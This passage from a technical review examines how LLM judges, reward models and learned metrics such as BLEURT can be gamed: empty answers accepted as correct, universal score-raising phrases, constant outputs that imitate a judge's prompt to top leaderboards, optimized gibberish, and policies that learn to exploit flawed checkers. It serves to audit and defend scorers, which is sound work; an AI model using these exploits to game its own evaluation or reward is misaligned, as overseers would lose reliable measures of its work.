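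The explanation is probably incomplete. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 62.3% of empty answers on NaturalReasoning when it was shown the question, and still accepted 50.1% when it wasn't. LLaMA3-70B also accepted more empty answers on AIME than on the much easier GSM8K, which is odd if it had to solve each problem first.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt is still easy to try, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics. They advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two free-form answers are equivalent. A judge of agents' messages could match "use the door on your left" with "take the left door" without knowing the room, but it would need more context to interpret "the other one". They report only false positives for the shortened prompt, so its effect on correct answers is unknown.

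They also asked four of the judges to reason step by step before deciding, and used the majority of five verdicts on each answer. The effect varied with the model and the subject. Qwen2.5-72B's rate dropped from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on GSM8K, where its rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Because the researchers introduced reasoning and voting together, it is unclear which of them caused the changes.

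Voting alone is a weak defence because repeated votes by one model strengthen whatever tendency the model already has. If a judge accepts an empty answer with probability 0.1, the majority of five independent votes accepts it less than 1% of the time, but if the probability is 0.9, the majority accepts it about 99% of the time.

Combining votes from different models may help more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested committees of judges against texts containing hidden instructions. One kind of attack succeeded 39% of the time against committees of three models, 27% against five and 19% against seven. In preliminary experiments, committees drawn from a single model family gained substantially less, because their members made the same mistakes. The judges named in the paper, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old.

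### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the flaw by training a new judge on examples of it. They started from an existing set of 160,000 answers graded by Qwen2.5-72B. They then had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as incorrect answers. A typical fragment includes the words "we need to find the sets A and B" but no solution.

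After training on all 180,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any single answer and benchmark. It agreed with human verdicts on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90, so it had not learned to reject everything.

The 20,000 fragments account for only part of the improvement. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty answers on average. Training on the original 160,000 examples alone cut this to 1.1%, even though the judge that supplied the labels had the same flaw. Adding the fragments mainly removed the remaining bad cases. On NaturalReasoning, for instance, acceptance of a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, and of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%.

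There is little evidence that the repair covers patterns unlike those in its training data. None of the ten test answers appeared among the fragments, but several closely resemble them. For example, "Let's solve this problem step by step." is the kind of sentence that opens a worked solution. The punctuation marks and foreign words are less similar, and the repaired judge rejected those too, but the judge trained without the fragments already rejected nearly all of them. The fragments clearly helped with a dissimilar pattern only in the cases of the blank space and the colon on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about having checked the work.

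A list of banned phrases would be an even weaker defense. The researchers searched a collection of about 1.5 million short texts for entries similar to three of their English phrases, then tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to 50% of the GSM8K questions and "mental process" to 16%. The researchers don't report results for the new phrases on the repaired judge.

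For agents' messages, it is more important that a judge reject fluent text with the wrong content. Training on the fragments teaches a judge that an introduction is not an answer, but not that "take the right door" contradicts "take the left door", so an audit has to include reversed messages as well as empty ones.

### Phrases that raise the score of any text

Besides testing empty answers, a developer should check whether adding a few words to a text can raise its score. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) did this in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* with judges from 2023 and earlier. The judges rated summaries and dialogue responses without a reference text. They either gave each text a score, for instance from 1 to 5 (absolute scoring), or estimated the probability that one text was better than another, averaged over both orders of presentation (pairwise comparison).

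The researchers looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text. Their program built the phrase one word at a time, each time adding the word that most raised the average score over 40 summaries or 24 dialogue responses. The judge during this search was FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the phrases on passages that the search had not used.

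With absolute scoring, four added words put nearly any text in first place. The average score for overall quality rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue responses. In pairwise comparison, the altered text's average chance of winning rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%, depending on the task.

Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can exploit an absolute scorer by moving the text into a region the model doesn't handle well. In a comparison, the same phrase has to beat whatever text is on the other side. The pairwise judge may also have been harder to fool because it was more accurate. Its rankings of summaries by overall quality had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, compared with 0.25 for absolute scores from the same model. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because both methods had a correlation of about 0.43 with human ratings for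 the continuity of dialogue responses, and absolute scores were still far easier to inflate.

The phrases also worked on judges that had not been queried during the search. Raina and colleagues tested them on absolute scores from Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. All three were very susceptible when scoring the continuity of dialogue. The effect was weaker when the stronger models scored overall quality, and the results on summaries were mixed. The researchers did not test transfer for pairwise judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites later evidence that text optimized against Llama-3-8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a private or expensive judge by optimizing text against a different model.

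As a defence, Raina and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, which flags texts to which a language model assigns low probability. They tested it on equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts and measured its performance with $F_1$, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that were altered and the share of altered texts that were flagged. The best $F_1$ scores ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, which they describe as fairly effective.

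That seems generous, because flagging every text in the balanced set would give 0.67. The reported figures imply that the filter would flag about 23% of the unaltered texts at best. It might also do badly on agents' messages, since a legitimate message in a new task can be improbable and an empty opening such as "Thought process:" is ordinary English.

### Constant answers that win on leaderboards

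Pairwise comparison isn't a general defence either. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models" in three public benchmarks that use a language-model judge, as described in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. A null model gives the same output to every instruction, so a human rater would never prefer its output to a real answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 compares each entrant's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers. The benchmark then reports the share that the entrant wins.

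Outputs that praised themselves as accurate, relevant and complete won less than 1% of comparisons. This judge was therefore much less susceptible to self-praise than UniEval, which had rated a similar line above human-written summaries.

A different kind of fixed output imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It confused the judge about which text to evaluate and won 76.8% of comparisons. Adding a prefix found by automated search raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time. The researchers assumed that the benchmark's instructions were secret, so they ran the search on a separate public set. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another pairwise benchmark, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which uses absolute scores.

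AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates to correct for judges' preference for long answers. Because the fixed output was short, this adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Zheng and colleagues found that a failed handwritten attack on an open judge is poor evidence that the judge is robust. Their handwritten output won 2.9% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. After a longer automated search, the output won about 95% with each judge.

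Keeping the exact prompt secret did not help much. With Llama-3-8B, an output optimized on paraphrases of the prompt still won 92.1% of comparisons that used the original wording. A perplexity filter also failed to catch the handwritten output, because the researchers had set its threshold high enough to let through every answer from the reference model.

These were deliberate attacks by people who knew roughly what the judge's prompt looked like. An agent limited to a few words per message can't fit an imitation of a prompt, but a developer who allows long messages should include such imitations in an audit.

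### Gibberish that reward models prefer to good answers

Random strings are easy to generate for an audit and obviously worthless as answers, but a judge can reject all of them and still have serious flaws. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed this for reward models, which are closely related to prompted judges. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences that returns a single number for an answer instead of a written verdict. The paper's main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

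The researchers trained a second language model to produce text that the reward model would score highly. Before scoring, a fixed mapping replaced each token in the text with a different one, so fluent sentences became gibberish. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty and required only the scores from the reward model.

For comparison, the researchers also scored random token sequences and answers by GPT-5. They collected eight outputs for each of 100 prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of outputs that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

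| Text | Mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second mapping | 43.78 | 100% |

Under the second mapping, the outputs averaged −18.15 before training, so the high scores came from the optimization and not from the mapping alone. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, had the same weakness, with success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%.

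Scores also depended on length. Under the first mapping, the reward model's average score was only about 7 for the first 1,792 tokens of the outputs, but above 30 for all 2,048. An audit that used only short strings could have missed the problem.

Developers of communicating agents would probably notice messages like these, which consist of repeated fragments of code and several languages. A KL penalty would also discourage them. The result is more useful for deciding how to audit a scorer. Random and optimized gibberish look equally meaningless to a reader, but the reward model scored them nearly 50 points apart. Optimization can also find fluent texts that exploit a scorer, and those would be harder to notice. The result doesn't show which flaws a policy finds in ordinary training.

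### Audits of newer judges

The judges in most of these experiments are out of date. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest in the ten-answer test, dates from May 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with judges released in 2026. The older results show some signs of progress. A GPT-4 model from 2023 already resisted plain self-praise, and GPT-o1 accepted 6.0% of the empty answers across the five benchmarks, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. But Claude 4's high rates on mathematics show that progress can be uneven. It is unclear whether current judges still accept empty answers, and there is even less evidence about added phrases and imitated prompts.

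The closest recent audit is in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which tested a judge trained to check responses against a list of criteria. The audit set contained 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones. The bad ones were divided equally among responses with no final answer, irrelevant responses, wrong but plausible ones, and ones designed to exploit weaknesses found by probing the judge. This design would suit an audit of agents' messages because it covers fluent errors as well as empty text.

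The judge, a purpose-built model from 2026, normally works alongside fixed, rule-based checks. With them, it wrongly accepted 11.5% of responses that had no final answer. Without them, it accepted 15.1% of those responses and 21.2% of the responses designed to exploit it, although its accuracy on ordinary responses was still 95.3%. The paper calls the differences between versions modest but argues that they matter in training, where a policy can repeatedly earn reward from the same false positive.

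## Estimating how much selection a score can bear

The harm a scorer's errors do depends on how many texts compete for the top score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the texts a model produces are worthless but outscore all the others. Best-of-$n$ selection then returns a worthless text whenever the sample includes at least one. The probability of that is:

$$1-0.99^{n}$$

The table also shows the average quality of the chosen text, in standard deviations above or below the average for ordinary texts. This column is based on the assumptions that score and quality are normally distributed among the ordinary texts, with a correlation of 0.6, and that a worthless text is three standard deviations below that average.

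| Candidates ($n$) | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.35 |
| 500 | 99% | −2.97 |

Quality rises as the developer selects from more candidates, up to about eight, and then falls. At 100 candidates, the selected text is worse on average than one picked at random.

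The usual agreement figures would barely show the problem. On ordinary texts, this scorer has a Kendall's tau of 0.41. Including the worthless texts lowers tau only to 0.38, because just 2% of pairs contain one. That drop is about half the gap between BERTScore and COMET on the 2019 English-to-German translations. A Pearson correlation is more sensitive to extreme values and could fall further, but only if the sample contains worthless texts. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a benchmark built from other systems' outputs may have none.

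A developer learns more by carrying out the planned selection and having people read the winners. If the developer intends to keep the best of 100 texts for each prompt, raters could check the winners for 50 prompts. In this example, about 32 of those 50 would be worthless.

### Noise, unfamiliar texts and deliberate search

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways a measure can fail as a target into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these categories to reward models.

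Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. The expected quality of a text with score $s$ is then:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any apparent gain is real. But expected quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind makes selection less useful but not harmful. It can't explain the falling quality in the table.

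Extremal failure happens when selection favors texts outside the range the scorer was fitted on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The drop in BLEURT's and COMET's accuracy on edited versions of good translations is probably an extremal failure.

In causal failure, the score rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer adds no information. If careful speakers mentioned a door's colour more often, a scorer fitted to their messages might reward colour words. An agent could then raise its score by adding colours without giving better directions.

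Adversarial failure requires someone who exploits the scorer for their own ends, as Zheng and colleagues did with their constant answers. A training algorithm has no such intentions, but it can also find errors that random sampling would miss. For example, Zhang and colleagues' optimized gibberish scored far higher than equally unfamiliar random strings. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

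Joar Skalse and colleagues give a definition that doesn't depend on the cause, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average score under the proxy, the measure used in place of the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

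BERTScore is hackable by this definition in the door example, where a policy that always says "take the right door" scores 0.96 and one that always uses a faithful rewording scores 0.93. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the main result, which is that apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Hardly any learned metric or judge could meet that condition, so a developer can assume that the scorer is hackable and try to find out how much optimization makes quality fall.

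### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this for reward models. Collecting human ratings at every stage of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

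They expressed the amount of optimization as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, this is 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.2 for the best of 500. The following curves described the gain in gold score over the starting model:

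$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. In the best-of-$n$ curve, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. They have similar roles in the reinforcement learning curve, although that formula fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The proxy's own score rises faster than $\alpha$ implies, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as regressional failure. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal failure.

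Further optimization starts to do harm at the point where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, this point is $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could bear more optimization. A larger policy gained less from optimization against the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar result, so a safe limit found for one method doesn't apply to the other.

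The curves also suggest that retraining the proxy during optimization would help. If a developer retrains it on fresh labels $k$ times at equal distances, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

These results are from 2022, on GPT-3 models, with another model used in place of human judgement. Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted there too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. However, the paper measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the output, and optimization might also game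 GPT-4's judgements.

Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit and may lead to overoptimization. Additional data helps slowly. With $p$ near 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation.

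None of these studies fitted a curve to a translation metric or to agents' messages. A developer could do so by having people rate the winners at several small values of $n$, fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and calculating the peak. But the curve assumes that quality declines smoothly, and rare exploits can violate that assumption. In the invented example, a curve fitted to the average quality at $n=1$, 2 and 4 puts the peak at well over 1,000 candidates, but the actual peak is at 8. With four or fewer candidates, the worthless texts seldom appear, so they have little effect on the average. The developer should have people rate the winners at the full planned strength of selection, and use the curve only as a rough guide.

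### When a KL penalty helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did no more to prevent this fall in true reward than stopping the training early would have. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether a KL penalty can work depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

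$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } t>0$$

If a score's error is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Their true quality is no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The reason lies in the cost of making a rare text slightly more common. If the starting model produces a text with probability $q$, and the new policy produces it with a small probability $a$ that is still much larger than $q$, then

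$$\mathrm{KL}\approx a\log\frac{a}{q}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts scoring at least $t$ have a heavy-tailed starting probability of $1/t^3$. If the policy raises this to $10/t$, the average score rises by about 10 for any $t$. The KL divergence is about 0.16 nats for $t=1{,}000$ but only about 0.003 for $t=100{,}000$, so a policy that produces rarer and more extreme errors can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence. If the starting probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the gain would require about 10 nats in both cases, and the KL penalty would have some effect.

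The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence from the starting model. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found none that would raise the score enough to outweigh a KL penalty. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They note that a stronger search might find strings that exploit the reward models more effectively.

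BERTScore and yes/no judges have a maximum score, so they cannot have heavy-tailed errors, but a KL penalty may still fail to protect them. If a policy switches entirely to texts that had a combined probability of $q$ under the starting model, the KL divergence is about $\log(1/q)$. Switching to the worthless 1% in the earlier example gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, less than choosing the best of 500 does. Always saying "right" where the starting model was equally likely to say "left" gives 0.7 nats, while producing the string found by the automated search would give more than 1,300. A KL penalty is therefore useful against gibberish but weak against scoring errors on text that the starting model already produces fairly often. Zhao and colleagues' model learned to answer "Thought Process:" despite such a penalty.

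Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without bound. But errors often depend on quality. A judge might be accurate on very good and very bad messages but erratic on middling ones. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go mostly to middling messages with large errors in their favour, so stricter selection eventually stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

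### Random errors and repeatable errors

But there is also evidence that models often learn well from imperfect rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. They deliberately corrupted the reward, which was the share of tests passed, and evaluated the trained models with the correct tests.

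The main experiment reversed every test result for a whole group of responses with probability $p$. With correct rewards, the model averaged 0.890 late in training. With $p$ at 5% to 20%, it averaged within one percentage point of that, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30% the model lost about two points, and at 40% and above the loss was substantial.

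The tolerance has a simple explanation. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of each response's advantage $A$, so the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A']=(1-2p)\,A$$

With $p=20\%$, the average update to the model has 60% of its normal strength and still points in the right direction. Errors that affect responses separately are more damaging because they also change the ranking within a group. Reversing individual responses' results with 10% probability lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891, though this comparison rests on few runs.

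The result doesn't extend to repeatable errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model was given a prompt, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. A response that earns an undeserved reward once will probably not earn it again under this setup, so the model has no pattern to learn. If an error is repeatable, a policy that finds it can exploit it thousands of times during training. The difference hardly matters in best-of-$n$ selection, because each text is scored only once and either kind of error can make it win.

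In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeatable errors. They trained small models on decimal addition and subtraction, and programmed specific faults into an otherwise correct checker. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", training collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under correct rewards.

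The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and then made up a result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$, which averages the advantage that correct rewards would give to the outputs containing it:

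$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern. Frequent patterns with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value tended to die out before the model could exploit them.

The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and accuracy plateaued. When it accepted errors in only one direction, it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result was worse. Using a correct checker at every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step.

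When the checker consistently rejected the same kinds of correct answers, accuracy suffered less, but the models' language could change. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to solve the problems in Chinese. Another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both still improved at arithmetic. A scorer that wrongly rejects ordinary wording could therefore cause language drift in communicating agents, even if they keep doing the task well.

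Repeatable errors are not always harmful either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP programming problems. One group trained with the original tests, which accept some wrong programs every time, and a comparison group trained with much more thorough tests. In the main model, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs. Yet on new problems scored by the thorough tests, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

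The undeserved rewards were also no more common at the end of the 400 training steps than at the start, probably because each flaw was specific to one exercise and rewarded a different wrong program, so the model had no single trick to reuse. The word "python", by contrast, worked on every problem. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" whatever the question, or a metric whose score barely changes when "left" is changed to "right", has a flaw more like the "python" one, because an agent could exploit it in many situations.

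A policy must also produce the flawed pattern often enough to learn from it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred.

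## Training a model on a learned metric

Learned metrics have flaws that nobody planted, unlike the "python" flaw, which researchers put in the checker on purpose. One way to find these flaws is to train a translation model to raise a metric's score and then read what the model writes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with six metrics in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. Some of the models trained to raise BLEURT or BARTScore ended up translating hundreds of different sentences into the same few strings.

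### Minimum risk training

Ordinary training gives a translation model a source sentence and makes each word of the human translation more probable. In minimum risk training, the model proposes several translations of its own, a metric compares each with the human translation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The risk is the expected loss over the training data:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{\hat y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y)$$

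Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of source sentences $x$ with their references $y$, and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of possible translations of $x$. $P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the translation $\hat y$. The loss $\Delta$ is low when the metric scores $\hat y$ highly against $y$. $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is too large to list, so Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per sentence. They found these by beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable ones at each step.

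The usual approximation rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they sum to one. If $Q_i$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $i$, $\Delta_i$ its loss and $\bar\Delta$ the average loss weighted by $Q$, then for one source sentence:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \log P_i}=Q_i\,(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)$$

Training moves against this derivative, so candidates with a below-average loss become more probable. GRPO also compares each text with the average of its group, but minimum risk training weights each candidate by its current probability and does not divide by the standard deviation. Minimum risk training can reward a nonsensical sentence only if that sentence is already among the 12 candidates.

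Yan and colleagues trained standard translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs. They then continued with minimum risk training, optimizing one of six metrics at a time (BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET or UniTE). UniTE is a learned metric like COMET that can compare a translation with the reference alone or with both the reference and the source. For each run, they took the checkpoint where the optimized metric peaked and measured how much every metric had changed.

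The table shows the changes for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. Training on BLEU changed nothing, because the researchers had already selected the starting model for its BLEU score.

| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | −0.2% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% |
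| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | −32% | −12% | −3% | −0.4% | +3% |

Training on BLEURT steadily raised the model's BLEURT score, by 15% in total, while its BLEU score fell from 28.4 to essentially zero and its COMET score turned negative.

### A hotel review as the translation of everything

The English-to-German test set had 3,003 sentences. The model trained on BLEURT translated 689 of them into the same German text, and another 386 into a version that differed by one capital letter. The text is a clumsy hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff twice. It also twice uses "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that roughly means "helphelpful".

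BLEURT scored this review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The review is therefore a universal output, meaning one that scores highly against unrelated references. If an agent could send it as a message when the reference was "take the left door", BLEURT would probably score it highly too.

Yan and colleagues also measured repetition by the entropy of the model's outputs, which is highest when every sentence is different. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The BLEURT-trained model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as if it had chosen each output at random from 96 sentences.

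BARTScore had a different universal output. After training on it, the German-to-English model often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. The two most common versions, which differed in the number of repetitions, appeared 141 and 137 times. In five of the six directions, training on BARTScore lowered the BLEU score by at least 98%. When the researchers trained on BARTScore's recall alone, which is the probability of the reference given the translation, the model learned suffixes that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

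BLEURT's failures depended on the target language. Translation from English to Chinese deteriorated much as English to German did, with BLEURT up 29% and BLEU down 97%. English to Finnish deteriorated less, with BLEURT up 2% and BLEU down 51%. In the three directions into English, BLEURT rose by less than 2%, BLEU fell by 1% to 7%, and COMET rose. A metric that performs well on English messages may therefore fail on messages in another language.

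### Two explanations and two repairs

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the training data. The English-German corpus contains many hotel reviews with near-identical sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so a translation model can easily produce them. BLEURT was also trained on translation data and a lot of synthetic text, and they suggest that this led it to score the same sentences too generously. This fits the finding that a policy exploits the flawed patterns it already produces fairly often.

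The reviews can't be the whole explanation, because German to English used the same corpus and BLEURT did not collapse there. BLEURT is probably also less reliable on German text than on English. The researchers did not test their explanation by removing the reviews and repeating the training.

They blame BARTScore's scoring method. It measures how easily a language model generates a text, and repeated simple words are easy to generate. Translation models also produce repetitions like these early in ordinary training.

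The first repair added the ordinary word-by-word loss back into the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The second term, the negative log-likelihood, grows when the model gives a low probability to the words of the human translation, so switching to the hotel review now raises the loss on every sentence. The researchers tested this with BLEURT on English-to-German translation. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level and the trained metrics rose. Stopping the original training before it collapsed gave larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

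The second repair was to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore prevented the collapse and improved COMET and UniTE scores. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. In both cases, the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits. An exploit now has to score well on both metrics, and the hotel review had driven BERTScore and COMET scores below zero.

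Yan and colleagues judged each model by metrics, not human ratings, so the evidence that these repairs improved the translations is indirect. They acknowledge that this method cannot detect a flaw that all the metrics share. The same problem affects the runs that did not collapse. Training on UniTE cut BLEU by a third, which the researchers think may be because the translations express the same meaning in different words. The drop could also come from small errors that UniTE does not penalize, and only human readers could tell whether it does.

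### BERTScore as a reward

Training did not game BERTScore in any of the six translation directions. The score peaked after 50 to 300 training steps, having gained less than 1%, and the other metrics changed little or improved. From Chinese to English, for example, COMET rose by 6%. The largest fall in BLEU was 1.8%.

BERTScore's formula may explain why a universal output would be harder to find for it than for BLEURT. High recall requires a close match for nearly every word of the reference, which no fixed sentence can provide for every reference. BLEURT's network has no built-in requirement to match each word.

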